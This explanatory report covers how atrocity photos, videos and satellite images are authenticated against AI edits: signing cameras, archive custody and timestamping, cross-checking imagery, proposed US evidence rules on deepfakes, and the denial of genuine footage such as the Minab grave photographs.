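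ProofMode, which came out of the work by WITNESS and the Guardian Project, leaves more to the user. It can work with pictures from the phone's normal camera, and for each one it produces a signed file containing the picture's hash and data from the phone's sensors. The user decides where to keep this file and who sees it. No organisation has to receive the original, which suits people who would rather not share their footage, but they then have to keep it safe themselves.

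Truepic, which co-founded C2PA, sells controlled capture to other businesses. Its Lens toolkit lets them build secure photo, video and audio recording into their own apps and attach Content Credentials. Truepic uses short-lived certificates so that, if an attacker steals a key, it can revoke some certificates without casting doubt on every picture its customers have taken.

The eyeWitness app has helped to secure convictions. On 21 September 2018 a military tribunal in Bukavu, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, convicted two militia leaders of murder and torture as crimes against humanity, and of looting and burning as war crimes. Both were commanders in the Democratic Forces for the Liberation of Rwanda, a rebel group, according to WITNESS's *Use of Video Evidence leads to Justice in Democratic Republic of Congo*. The tribunal sentenced them to life in prison and ordered compensation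 ranging from 5,000 dollars for each victim of burning to 25,000 for each victim of murder. According to *New technology used in Congolese trial for first time*, this was the first time a Congolese court trying mass crimes had seen audiovisual evidence, which included photos and videos from the eyeWitness app.

Debevoise & Plimpton's *Pro Bono Project Leads to Crimes Against Humanity Ruling in the DRC* (2018) calls the app's footage central to the convictions, but the law firm had worked on the app from the beginning and had an interest in its success. The militia killed 48 people in the villages of Kamananga and Lumenje in May 2012, according to TRIAL International's *Kamananga and Lumenje* (2019). eyeWitness did not release its app until 2015, so its users must have recorded what remained, such as injuries, graves or damaged houses. Such pictures can help prove that a massacre took place,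 but the link to the two commanders had to come largely from other evidence.

The case is good evidence that a court will accept images from a controlled-capture app and convict partly on the basis of them. It is much weaker evidence that signing helps against removal edits, because the tribunal did not have to choose between a signed photograph with an officer in it and a convincing unsigned version without him. A signature should help most when a court faces that choice.

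### Phones, cameras and satellites in late 2026

Google's Pixel 10 phones attach Content Credentials to every photograph taken with the built-in camera app. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, say that these are the first Pixels to do so, and that the app reached Assurance Level 2, the highest security rating in C2PA's conformance programme. Apple's Reference Image mode is optional and works with the main camera of the two iPhone 18 Pro models.

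Professional cameras usually need a separate service or licence to sign images. Canon (2026) began rolling out a system for news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in May 2026. It supports the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II, issues their certificates and supplies trusted timestamps. Stout reported in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that Sony has opened its service to individuals as well as news organisations. A photographer with a supported Alpha or FX camera pays $24.99 a year for the signing licence, which covers still images only. For news organisations, Sony also supports signed video on several models, including the Alpha 1 II, the Alpha 9 III, the FX3 and a professional camcorder, the PXW-Z300.

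Automatic signing matters a great deal for atrocity evidence because fighters who film their own crimes, as Al-Werfalli's comrades apparently did, are unlikely to buy a licence or switch on a special mode. A phone that signs every picture might sign theirs too. If investigators later seized the phone, they could use the signed original to show that a man had been removed from the version the fighters posted online. So far this applies better to photographs than to video, and the incriminating material in the Al-Werfalli case was video.

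Signing is even less developed for satellite images, and no commercial operator appears to sign them on board as a regular service. Crosby and Brenning, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, have published a hardware design for doing so. A tamper-resistant unit on the satellite, with its own clock and location sensor, signs each image together with the time and place of capture. Customers could then check an image without having to trust the operator. To test the whole system, equipment on the ground emits a unique signal, the satellite records it, and a checker compares the signed image with a log of what the equipment sent.

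The European Space Agency (ESA) describes a different approach in a project called SITH. It would trace which companies had handled a piece of satellite data and use background checks and certifications to assess how trustworthy each one is. That could help a buyer avoid a dishonest reseller, but it would offer less protection if a company with a good record altered an image.

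## The case for custody records and independent copies

The fighters who filmed the Al-Werfalli videos had no signing cameras, and most people who film atrocities today don't use them either. Archivists and open-source investigators therefore start from whatever file they can get. They think its integrity depends on collecting it early, documenting everything that happens to it afterwards, and checking it against records other people hold.

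### Footage that disappears

Kayyali (2022), in *Digital Memory, Evidence, and Social Media*, writes that the Syrian Archive was founded in 2014, when it had become clear that social media posts were both a memory of the war and possible evidence of crimes. Platforms were deleting many of those posts.

In 2023, BBC reporters tested how quickly platforms remove such footage by uploading four videos of attacks on civilians in Ukraine from new accounts. Instagram removed three of them within a minute. YouTube age-restricted the same three and removed them ten minutes later. It rejected the reporters' appeal, which described the videos as evidence of war crimes. Four videos are far too few to estimate a removal rate, but they show how little time an archive may have to save a copy.

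Platforms may also be more likely to delete original footage than edited versions, because they screen for blood and bodies. If one person posts the original video of a killing and another posts a copy with the body erased, an investigator who searches a month later might find only the edited copy.

OHCHR advises investigators to judge how likely an item is to disappear, based on who seems to have posted it, where it is, and what the platform's rules allow. If the risk is high, they should immediately collect the most reliable version they know of, then look for earlier or better ones. Saving only the link is not enough because, as Gómez (2026) points out in *Building OSINT evidence databases*, a link in a spreadsheet does not guarantee that the material will stay available or unchanged. Her organisation, HURIDOCS, which builds information systems for human rights groups, offers a browser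 extension called Preserve that captures online content and key metadata.

### From download to courtroom

The Berkeley Protocol remains the main guide to what happens next, and the 2022 edition appears to be the latest. Some revision may follow, because UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center is asking users in its *Call for Feedback* where the Protocol falls short and where investigators who work with AI most need guidance.

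Suppose an archive finds the brigade's edited video on Thursday. The collector first makes sure her computer's clock is accurate, preferably by synchronising it with a time server, because every later entry depends on it. She downloads the file in its native format, or the closest she can get, and notes any conversion her software makes. She records the computer's IP address and any assumed identity she used to reach the page. The software computes a hash, and the archive gives the item a unique number.

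From then on the archive keeps a chain of custody. Investigators used to do this on paper, with a form attached to each item that listed everyone who had handled, analysed or modified it, according to The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters*. A digital version for the brigade's video might look like this:

| Time | Person | Action | Hash begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 14:02 | Collector | Downloads the video from the brigade's page | 9b1e |
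| Thursday, 14:20 | Collector | Moves the master copy to offline storage | 9b1e |
| Friday, 10:30 | Analyst | Makes a working copy | 9b1e |
| Friday, 11:15 | Analyst | Brightens the working copy and cuts it to 90 seconds | 42d7 |
| Three years later | Archivist | Sends a copy of the master to the prosecutor | 9b1e |

The defence can see from the log that the brightened clip is a different file, and can ask for the master to compare the two. If the analyst had removed somebody from the working copy, the master would still show him. This is why OHCHR wants archives to keep the master and the working copy on separate systems where possible. It also recommends software that logs what each user does, and a storage platform with one part connected to the internet and another disconnected.

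To protect against disk failure, OHCHR repeats the usual advice of information technology experts to keep at least three copies, on at least two types of storage, with one copy in a different place. It also suggests recomputing the hashes of random samples to check that files have not decayed. This is a good way to detect a failing disk, but it is unlikely to catch a single removal edit. If an archive holds 15 million files and checks 10,000 of them at random every month, it has about a 0.8% chance of checking a particular file within a year. A computer can recheck the whole collection unattended, though that takes longer.

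Gómez adds that the database should keep the video, the information recorded about it, and the investigators' interpretation of it in separate places. For example, "the brigade posted this on Wednesday" belongs in the collection record, while "no officer was present" belongs with the interpretation. This separation lets investigators trace every finding that relied on an edited video if an unedited version turns up later.

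### Mnemonic's archives

The Syrian Archive was the first of four country archives, followed by those for Yemen, Sudan and Ukraine. An organisation called Mnemonic has run them together since 2017. Exposing the Invisible's *Investigating Visual Media Conflict and Power* quotes Mnemonic's Deutch as saying that the Syrian methods could be adapted to other places where people needed to preserve evidence of abuses but had little support for doing so. Rights CoLab, which profiles human rights organisations, says the collection holds more than 15 million items and calls it the largest digital archive devoted exclusively to human rights abuses.

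The Syrian Archive adapted its process from a model lawyers use for electronic documents in lawsuits. Before collecting anything, the staff set up a standard list of metadata fields and a database of sources they considered credible. The sources include public social media accounts and channels, and people and organisations who send material directly. An archive that follows known accounts can download a post before a platform deletes it or the owner replaces it.

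Collecting on this scale is in tension with the warning against over-collection in OHCHR's Berkeley Protocol, which is partly meant to protect the privacy of people in the footage. The Protocol says investigators should be able to explain why each item might be relevant, but accepts that they may err on the side of collecting too much early on, when relevance is hard to judge.

Removal edits strengthen the case for collecting broadly. When investigators find forty versions of one video, thirty-nine of them look redundant, but one of those may be the only version that still shows an officer who was removed from the rest. Software that discards near-duplicates could be especially harmful, because it is built to treat two files as duplicates even when an edit has changed a few per cent of the picture. The drawback of keeping everything is that nobody can closely examine 15 million items, so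 an item's presence in an archive is not evidence that anyone has verified it.

### Tampering inside the archive

An archivist with full access could replace the master copy with an edited one and rewrite the hash and the log to match. The archive therefore has to place some record outside its staff's control soon after collection.

The archive can send the hash to an independent timestamp service of the kind that C2PA uses, or write it to a public blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers hold and no single party can secretly rewrite. *Blockchain Timestamping Guide* (Hepp, 2025), a timestamping company's explainer, compares the two. Neither requires the archive to show anyone the video, which matters if it contains a witness's face.

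An archive doesn't have to publish millions of separate hashes. Suppose it collects four videos on Thursday, with hashes h₁ to h₄. It combines them in pairs and publishes only the last result, r:

a = H(h₁, h₂)

b = H(h₃, h₄)

r = H(a, b)

To prove later that the third video belonged to Thursday's batch, the archivist hands over the video, h₄ and a. Anyone can hash the video to get h₃, combine it with h₄ to get b, and combine a with b to get r. If somebody has changed even one pixel of the video since Thursday, the result will not match the published r. The proof stays short as the collection grows, and for 15 million files the archivist would need to hand over only 24 hashes with the video.

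Starling Lab, a research centre at Stanford and the University of Southern California, registered pictures by the war photographer Ron Haviv on a blockchain. The lab's *Creating the First Cryptographic Archive for a War Crimes Investigation* describes how the team rephotographed the originals with a digital camera connected to a phone with a secure chip. An app on the phone then hashed, signed and registered each file. The lab later worked with Hala Systems on a project about bombed Ukrainian schools. Starling Lab's *New Evidence Techniques Document Bombed Ukrainian Schools For ICC* presents the project as an attempt to show that the lab's methods could meet the International Criminal Court's standards.

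A timestamp does not prevent all tampering by an insider. He could edit the video before anyone sends off its hash. He could also register both versions on Thursday and later produce whichever one suits him, though this is easier to detect if every published entry includes the item's number and web address and a court can inspect the full list. If he has destroyed the original, the timestamp will prove that the surviving file is not the one registered, but it cannot recover the removed footage of the officer.

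An independent copy must be held by somebody else. Three backups under one administrator give little protection against that administrator, and automatic synchronisation can copy an edited file over the good ones. A copy at a second institution with its own staff and passwords is much harder to corrupt. For Syria, one natural candidate is the UN's International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM), which the General Assembly set up in 2016. According to Opinio Juris' *Lessons from and for Syria* (2025), it is designed to build cases and preserve evidence without being tied to a particular court. Internet Archive Switzerland's *Endangered Archives* proposes working with UNESCO and other partners on a broader digital haven for records at risk from conflict and disaster.

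A timestamp and a second copy work best together. If two institutions hold different versions of a video, a court can compute both hashes and see which one matches the public record. The second copy is stronger evidence if the second institution downloaded the video itself, since the first archive might have altered its copy before sharing it. Separate downloads often have different hashes, so investigators would then have to compare the images instead.

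### Edits made before collection

If a brigade edits an officer out of a video before the archive finds it, the master copy, the timestamp and the second institution's copy will all preserve the edited version. This is the main objection to relying on custody records, and the archive cannot answer it by improving its own procedures. Archivists and investigators can partly answer it by starting the record earlier and looking for other evidence of the same scene.

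In December 2024, the month the Assad government fell, the IIIM issued *Guiding Principles on collecting and preserving evidence* (2024) for people in Syria who might come across evidence before any investigator did. The IIIM asks them to document an item in its earliest state and, if they have to move it, to note when they did so, where they found it and who took it where. It also asks them to treat their own photographs and notes as evidence and to start a custody log as soon as possible. For a video, the equivalent is to find the person who filmed it and get the file from their phone, which may work with a frightened passer-by but is unlikely to work with a brigade's media centre.

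The second answer relies on the material surrounding an image. Starling Lab's *Preserving History in the Age of AI*, about Christopher Morris's photographs from Panama, argues that a photograph needs its "web of context" as well as a signature on its pixels. This context includes the contact sheets with the frames before and after, the press passes that prove the photographer had access, and the photographer's recorded account. The neighbouring frames are probably the most useful against removal edits, because someone who erases a man from one frame also has to erase him from the others or get rid of them.

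Footage from other people can serve the same purpose, but investigators have to be careful about what it confirms. The Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt*, by three WITNESS staff members, discusses a video of an Israeli strike on a street in Tehran in June 2025. (OSINT, or open-source intelligence, is a common name for open-source investigation.) Some fact-checkers matched the buildings to real ones, compared the video with other footage and declared it genuine. However, AI-detection specialists noticed blurring around parts of the frame that could suggest inpainting, and thought that people and motorcycles near the explosion moved oddly. Nobody disputed that the strikes had happened, but it remained unclear whether the video was authentic.

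Matching the buildings shows where a scene was filmed, and other footage may confirm that a strike took place. A removal edit can easily pass both tests, because everything it leaves in the frame is real. To expose one, investigators need a second view of the same spot at the same moment. If an officer stood in a yard for forty seconds and only his own men were filming, there may be no such view. Comparison is much more promising for things that stay in place, such as houses, trenches and graves.

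### Checking a suspect satellite image

Suppose a ministry releases a satellite image dated 12 April that shows an empty field, but survivors say twenty houses stood there until the end of the month. In the open-source investigation newsletter *OSINT Field Notes #13*, Strick (2026) recommends asking whether an image supports the claim attached to it. This involves checking the image's source, location and date as well as its pixels. An investigator can check these for the ministry's image in roughly the following order.

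**The original scene.** Satellite operators give each scene an identifier, which often contains the date and time of capture. The investigator asks the ministry for the identifier and uses it to get a separate copy from the operator. If the operator's copy shows houses, aligning the two images and subtracting one from the other will outline what is missing from the ministry's version. If the ministry refuses to name the scene, the investigator can search the operator's catalogue for images of the village on that date. *Advanced geospatial intelligence (GEOINT) with satellite imagery*, a European Broadcasting Union guide, advises journalists to record the provider, capture date, web address and sensor, and to hash the file.

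The location needs checking too, since a real image of another field would support the ministry just as well as an edited one. In March 2026 the Tehran Times published before-and-after images of what it called an American radar site in Qatar. Strick recounts that the German broadcaster DW traced the images to a US naval base in Bahrain and found that AI had generated the "after" image. SpaceNews' *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?* also identifies the location as Bahrain.

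Next, the investigator looks for images from shortly before and after. If the houses are visible on 9 and 15 April, their absence on the 12th is almost impossible to explain without an edit, because nobody demolishes and rebuilds twenty houses in six days. If they are visible on the 9th and gone on the 15th, somebody may really have destroyed them, and the investigator should look for rubble, vehicle tracks and burn marks. Clean grass three days after a demolition would be suspicious. EBU's guide warns against treating a language model's description of a satellite image as fact, because the model may mistake a shadow for a building or a cloud for smoke.

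A second image is a better check if it comes from a different operator, because more images from the same company do not help if that company altered them, by choice or under compulsion. In 2013 Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported that an aerial image he had bought of Volkel Air Base, in the Netherlands, showed trees, fields and invented roads where a weapons storage area should have been. A second copy from the same seller might have contained the same alterations.

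Strick gives two examples in which another provider's images exposed such a change. Yandex Maps covered a Russian military facility near St Petersburg with repeated squares of fake trees, while images from other providers showed the buildings and paved areas. The repetition made the edit fairly easy to see, but Strick notes that an edit made with generative AI could have been harder to identify from the image alone. Naver Maps, a South Korean service, showed copied forest over a military area in Seoul. Google Earth had blurred the same area, so an investigator who stopped at Google Earth would have learned only that somebody wanted it hidden. Esri's World Imagery Wayback, an archive of older map versions, showed the buildings and roads.

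The second source has to be a different satellite. Map services license pictures from the same few operators, so two websites may match because they display the same image. The investigator should look up who captured each picture before counting it as independent.

Radar satellites provide a second type of sensor. They send out radio waves and record the echo, so they can work at night and through cloud. Bellingcat's *Grain Trail* (2023) tracked Russian ships at the Avlita grain terminal in occupied Crimea during the first year of the full-scale invasion. Images from the company Planet showed ships there on 148 days, and a detection tool that used radar from Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites found them on another 31 days.

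For the village, a radar image from around 12 April would be a strong check. Painting grass over the houses in a colour photograph would not change the radar data, and walls and metal roofs usually return a much stronger echo than a field. To fake the radar image too, the editor would need access to a separate archive and would have to produce a convincing echo for an empty field. Sentinel-1 radar data are free, though Williams (2026), in *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*, found that their release over Gaza was delayed by 24 hours.

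Radar is less useful for small objects. In its usual mode, Sentinel-1 can separate features about 20 metres apart, which is enough to detect a cluster of houses but far too coarse for a single grave or parked truck. If the ministry had erased a row of graves instead, the investigator would need sharper images from a commercial satellite that had passed over the field while the graves were visible.

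## Whether existing rules of evidence are enough

If somebody offers the ministry's picture of an empty field in court, a judge has to decide whether to admit it, and lawyers disagree about whether the ordinary rules of evidence are good enough for that. This debate is best documented in the United States. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the Federal Rules of Evidence, has been debating AI fakes since October 2023, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact*.

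Most atrocity trials take place outside the United States. International judges sit without juries, so they can admit a doubtful image and give it little weight later. If an American judge admits a false video, jurors see it and may find it hard to put out of their minds. The decision to admit evidence therefore matters more in American jury trials, and the committee has been trying to get that decision right.

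### The threshold in Rule 901(a)

To authenticate an exhibit under Rule 901(a), the party offering it needs only enough evidence "to support a finding" that the exhibit is what the party claims it is. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find that the exhibit is probably genuine. If so, the jury decides whether it is. Testimony from a witness who knows the scene usually meets this standard. Some items, such as newspapers, need no witness because Rule 902 treats them as self-authenticating.

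Suppose a former officer is on trial over killings in a yard, and his lawyer offers a video of the yard that does not show the officer. One of the officer's soldiers testifies that he witnessed the events himself and that the video shows what happened. After hearing the prosecution's doubts, the judge thinks there is a 40% chance that the video is genuine. She should still admit it if a reasonable jury could believe the soldier.

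In *Deepfakes Reach the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Capra (2024) warns that a judge applying the "mild standards" of Rule 901 could admit a fake, jurors could believe it because fakes are hard to spot, and the trial could reach the wrong result. Capra is a law professor at Fordham University and, as the committee's reporter, researches and drafts its proposals.

### The case for leaving the rules alone

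Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, argued in a 2020 article that courts already have the tools to deal with deepfakes, and Starling Lab (2026) reports that she still thinks so. The committee took much the same view in 2024. According to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, it pointed out that federal courts had coped with forged evidence for years and already expected anyone who alleged hacking to offer some proof of it.

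In the yard case, under existing rules, the prosecutor could cross-examine the soldier about who filmed the video and how the lawyer got it. She could also call a forensic expert and, if she had another copy of the video, play it to the jury.

Several people defended this approach when the committee met in May 2026, according to minutes attached to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). One unnamed member said that litigants had long had to call experts when somebody claimed a signature was forged. Another pointed out that offering fake evidence is a crime, which discourages people from trying it. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Department of Justice said that prosecutors and courts had been handling photoshopped evidence for many years.

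The comparison with forged signatures is weaker for removal edits. A man whose signature is forged knows he did not sign and can object. But when an officer is erased from a video, the people who know he was there may be dead or on his side. A prosecutor who has never heard that he was there has no reason to ask witnesses about him. Criminal penalties may also be ineffective, since the editor may live in another country and the lawyer who offers the video may sincerely believe it is genuine.

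### What draft Rule 901(c) would change

Supporters of a special procedure think AI has made the old comparison misleading. Delfino (2025), a law professor who sent the committee her own proposal, argued that witness testimony and metadata checks may not be enough to detect AI manipulation. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, accepted that courts had handled forgeries capably, but he thought AI fakes were different because they are very easy to make and very hard to detect, and because video and audio can have an outsized effect on a jury.

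The committee has therefore drafted, but not approved, a new Rule 901(c). Under the draft, a party objecting that an exhibit was "fabricated, in whole or in part, by generative artificial intelligence" must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it was. Calling a video a deepfake is not enough. Without this step, any party could force the other side to prove that every recording it offered was real.

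If the opponent succeeds, the proponent must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. (One sentence in Furman's summary mistakenly gives this second burden to the opponent, but the text of the rule gives it to the proponent.) In a draft note to the rule, the committee explains that a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily be enough at this stage, because the witness may honestly mistake a fake for a genuine item. In the yard case, if the prosecutor made the first showing, the judge who put the chance that the video was authentic at 40% would have to exclude it.

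The opponent must also give reasonable notice before trial, unless the court orders otherwise, so the other side has time to respond. If the judge admits the item, the opponent can still argue to the jury that it is fake. Furman compared this to an allegedly coerced confession, which a judge screens first and a defendant can attack again at trial.

Reporters often discuss this draft together with draft Rule 707, but Rule 707 applies when a party openly offers an AI system's output without an expert witness. Suppose a prosecutor wants to show the jury a program's count of the ruined houses in a satellite image. Under Rule 707, she would have to establish that the program's methods were reliable, ordinarily through an expert. If the defence claimed that someone had used generative AI to add the ruins to the image, that objection would come under Rule 901(c).

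Both drafts could apply in the same dispute. A detector's result indicating that a photograph has been altered is itself AI output, so a party who wanted to present that result to a jury without an expert would presumably have to satisfy Rule 707.

Proposed Rule 707 got further than the deepfake draft. The judiciary published it for comment in August 2025 and received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. The committee revised the text in May 2026 but did not republish it, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule was more than three years from taking effect in any form.

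### How well people judge authenticity

Rule 901(a) can have a low threshold because the jury is supposed to detect fakes that the judge admits. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier tested whether people can do this by asking 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarised the study in November.

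Overall, the participants did slightly but significantly worse than chance. They were at chance on images and audio, and below it on video and text. They tended to accept synthetic images and audio as genuine, and to dismiss genuine video and text as fabricated. Legal training gave no advantage. Confidence was also a poor indicator of accuracy, as participants felt surest about the type of material they judged worst.

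These results count against relying on jurors to recognise a fake by looking at it. They are weaker evidence against cross-examination and expert testimony, because the participants judged isolated items, with no witness to question or file history to examine. Participants also had to tell authentic items from AI-generated ones, whereas an edited video of the yard is mostly authentic. People would probably find one altered patch of wall no easier to spot than a wholly synthetic scene, but the results do not establish how well they would do.

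The study also raises a difficulty for supporters of draft Rule 901(c), which would give judges a larger share of the decision. Capra argued in May that judges see many cases and will gain experience, while Shapiro doubted that moving the decision to them would help when the fakes are so hard to detect. If judges are no better than anyone else at recognising fakes by eye, the draft's benefit must come from the higher burden of proof and the evidence it would push proponents to produce.

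### Why the committee has waited

The main reason the committee gave for not proposing Rule 901(c) in May 2026 was that courts had seen few deepfake disputes. It relied partly on a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, which wrote to all federal trial judges in January 2026. Of the 931 who replied (45%), only 15 (1.6%) reported a deepfake challenge, and according to Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, most of those 15 had seen just one.

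The other answers give the committee less reason to wait. Among judges who had not encountered the problem, 82% said they would want some initial showing before looking into a claim of fabrication, as the draft would require, and a narrow majority thought the rules should change. The survey is good evidence that American judges are not yet spending much time on deepfake disputes, but it cannot count the altered images that nobody challenged. This matters a great deal for removal edits, because a successful one gives the other side nothing to object to.

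One judge who replied to the survey described such a failure. According to the minutes attached to Furman's report, a defendant had pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice for fabricating audiovisual evidence that led to another person's indictment. Brinsa, a consultant who went through the committee's papers, adds that this happened in a federal court in Texas and that the defendant was a confidential informant who had given the material to the government. Prosecutors later had the case against the indicted person dismissed, without an explanation on the docket, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant.

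Nobody has established that the informant used AI, and Brinsa writes that nothing in the public record suggests a forensic examination exposed the fabrication. The case shows that false recordings can get someone charged with a crime, which is worrying whatever tool made them, but it is weak support for a rule limited to generative AI.

The Justice Department also had practical objections. Shapiro said that the draft might encourage parties to raise deepfake claims, which would delay trials and force the government to routinely hire experts. She also expected judges to excuse criminal defendants from giving notice, since defendants do not like to reveal their strategy. Another member imagined a defence lawyer playing a fake video of a prosecution witness that the government had never seen. Capra replied that the draft would give the government more protection against such a video than it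 has now. The federal public defender on the committee wanted to publish the draft for comment, because he thought the problem was coming and the courts should act before it arrived.

Furman noted that the draft could not take effect before December 2028, even if the committee published it that summer. He still suggested hearing from technical experts and litigators first because the members disagreed so widely, and nobody objected. The committee would meanwhile keep the wording ready in case it was needed.

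That meeting took place in Boston on 15 October 2026. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told the committee that AI images keep improving and that she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting them. She said that there is no universal check because each company runs its own watermarking system. She expected these systems to improve but not to become completely reliable. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, said that people cannot tell the output of recent models from authentic material and that such output now takes little time or money to produce. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) led with OpenAI's warning.

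Both speakers know the technology well, but Anderson's claim about future detection is a prediction. Both also work on provenance systems, including C2PA's, which become more important if detection fails. Brinsa makes this point but accepts that their assessment was honest.

The committee does not appear to have formally voted on Rule 901(c) since then. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project. The senior committee that would have to approve publication next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. If it released a draft next summer, the new rule would presumably take effect in December 2029 under the usual timetable.

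### The draft applied to a removal edit

If someone used a diffusion model to remove the officer from the yard video, the draft's words "in whole or in part" would appear to cover the edit. The draft defines generative AI as a system that imitates the characteristics of its input data to create synthetic content, and the generated patch of wall where the officer stood fits that definition. But "fabricated" is a slightly awkward word for a video changed only by removing a man. A rival proposal by Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and the legal scholar Maura Grossman would avoid this problem. According to NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025), it refers to evidence "altered or fabricated, in whole or in part" by AI.

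The first showing is the harder problem for the prosecutor. If an archive saved the video before the edit, she will easily meet the standard by playing both versions. But the new rule would add little in that case, because she could also play both under the existing rules, and a jury that saw the officer in only one version would probably hold it against him.

If she has no other copy, her only evidence may be a survivor's memory of the officer standing by the wall. In May, Shapiro asked how an opponent could make the first showing if AI fakes are undetectable. Capra acknowledged the difficulty but thought other signs could be enough, such as which device the file came from. Furman thought the showing might be fairly easy, and suggested that a defendant could make it by swearing that he was not the person in a government video.

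By that reasoning, the survivor's testimony might be enough too. However, the officer could have been standing just outside the frame, or the survivor could be remembering a different day. Even a judge who believed the survivor might want some reason to think that generative AI was responsible. The draft would make the most difference in cases like this one, where there is some evidence of a removal but no unedited copy. The outcome of its first step is also hardest to predict in those cases.

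In a memo of 15 September 2026, Capra proposed listing eight kinds of facts that could support the first showing. According to Brinsa, these include missing or odd metadata, inconsistent timestamps, unexplained edits, gaps in the chain of custody, and the absence of the native file when a party offers a later version. The list also includes independent evidence that contradicts the item, which would help the survivor. At most two of the eight concern what a person can see or hear in the recording.

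This fits removal edits well, because a good one leaves little to see. But several of these facts are also true of most genuine footage from a war, which has usually passed through platforms and other people's phones before an archive finds it. The officer's lawyer could use the same list against a genuine video that shows him in the yard. If the judge accepted that as a first showing, testimony from the passer-by who filmed it would not ordinarily be enough to admit the video. The prosecutor would need further evidence, such as a custody log that begins soon after filming or a copy that a second archive downloaded independently. Judges could reduce the problem by refusing to treat missing metadata as suspicious when a platform's normal processing explains it.

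The draft does not appear to cover edits made without generative AI. An editor could cover the officer by copying another stretch of wall over him, or cut the seconds in which he appears. Ordinary Rule 901(a) would then apply, and the soldier's testimony would probably satisfy it. A video program that fills the gap with real pixels from neighbouring frames is harder to classify. Each method removes the officer, and the prosecutor may be unable to tell which one the editor used.

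Capra told the committee that the limit was deliberate, because other fakes are much easier to detect. That is doubtful for a small removal against a plain background, which a skilled retoucher can do by hand. Furman asked whether the rule should cover every claim of fakery, which would also spare the committee from defining generative AI. Capra was reluctant because the change would unsettle established law on matters such as social media evidence.

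Wang, Cerrone and Sevier would keep the focus on AI but lower the opponent's initial burden. Under their proposal (summarised on Legal Theory Blog), the opponent would need only a "specific, articulable basis" for believing that AI had generated or materially altered the evidence. The proponent would then have to prove authenticity to the same higher standard, and courts would routinely consider provenance, custody and expert opinion. A survivor who could describe where the officer stood, and for how long, would have a better chance under this test than under the committee's draft. The test would also make it easier for a defendant to exclude a genuine video whose provenance and custody were poorly documented.

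## The case that denying genuine evidence is the greater danger

WITNESS, the video advocacy group that helped build early capture tools, considers rejecting genuine footage a bigger danger than accepting altered footage. It expects AI to do most of its harm to true records.

*Truth, Trust, and AI*, a Just Security article by writers from WITNESS and a research project at Swansea University, argues that accusing someone of faking a video is easy, but disproving the accusation takes time, skill and sometimes a forensic expert. People who film atrocities rarely have these resources. If courts and newsrooms respond by asking for more technical proof, they add to the burden on those people but not on the accuser. The article calls this risk "epistemic injustice". The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Robert Chesney had already written about the liar's dividend in 2018.

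A government that wants to hide a row of graves can erase them from a picture or claim that the graves in it are fake. Denial requires no software and can be used against pictures the government has never possessed. But it leaves the graves in the picture, where someone can verify them later.

### The graves at Minab

On 28 February 2026, US strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, then posted an aerial photograph of rows of freshly dug graves. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that some Iranian opposition accounts abroad immediately called the photograph AI-generated.

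Alimardani, who works on AI threats at WITNESS, told the Reuters Institute (*Trolling, memes and deepfakes*, 2026) that people dismissed images from Minab because "the lighting is too good" or because a scene looked like a performance. She described the method as "just vibes". In India, a lawyer with a large following said the photograph of the graves was real but showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. His post had more than 600,000 views by the time the fact-checking site Alt News (2026) examined it. The claims that the picture was AI-generated and that it was an old photograph of Indonesia contradict each other, but either one gave people a reason to ignore the graves.

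Alt News ran a reverse image search, which led to Araghchi's post. It also found that Reuters had published the picture on 2 March, crediting Iranian sources. The Iranian embassy in India had posted four photographs of the burial site, and Alt News matched one of them to Minab Cemetery on Google Maps. Alimardani and Rigot cite a separate verification by the journalist Malachy Browne.

The location rules out Indonesia, and several consistent views of a real cemetery make it very unlikely that the whole scene was generated. Alt News did not examine the pixels, and the photographs it used came from Iranian official sources or their media partners. Its checks therefore would not rule out a small edit, but the people who denied the graves had not alleged one.

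Another widely shared picture of the burials was fake, which made the denials easier. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that it did not match the images from Iranian state media, and Siwei Lyu, a forensics expert at the University at Buffalo, judged it to be AI-generated. Alimardani argues that exposing one such image can undermine trust in the genuine ones.

### The photograph from Al Shifa

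On 1 April 2024, just after the Israeli army ended a two-week siege of Al Shifa hospital in Gaza City, the photographer Mahmoud Shalha took a picture of two wounded men in wheelchairs. Somebody edited the picture to give one of them a third leg. The edit worked only if viewers noticed the extra leg, unlike most alterations, which are meant to go unnoticed. Extra limbs were a well-known fault of AI image generators, so the leg made a real photograph look AI-generated. Accounts supporting Israel shared the edited picture as proof that Palestinians were inventing their injuries.

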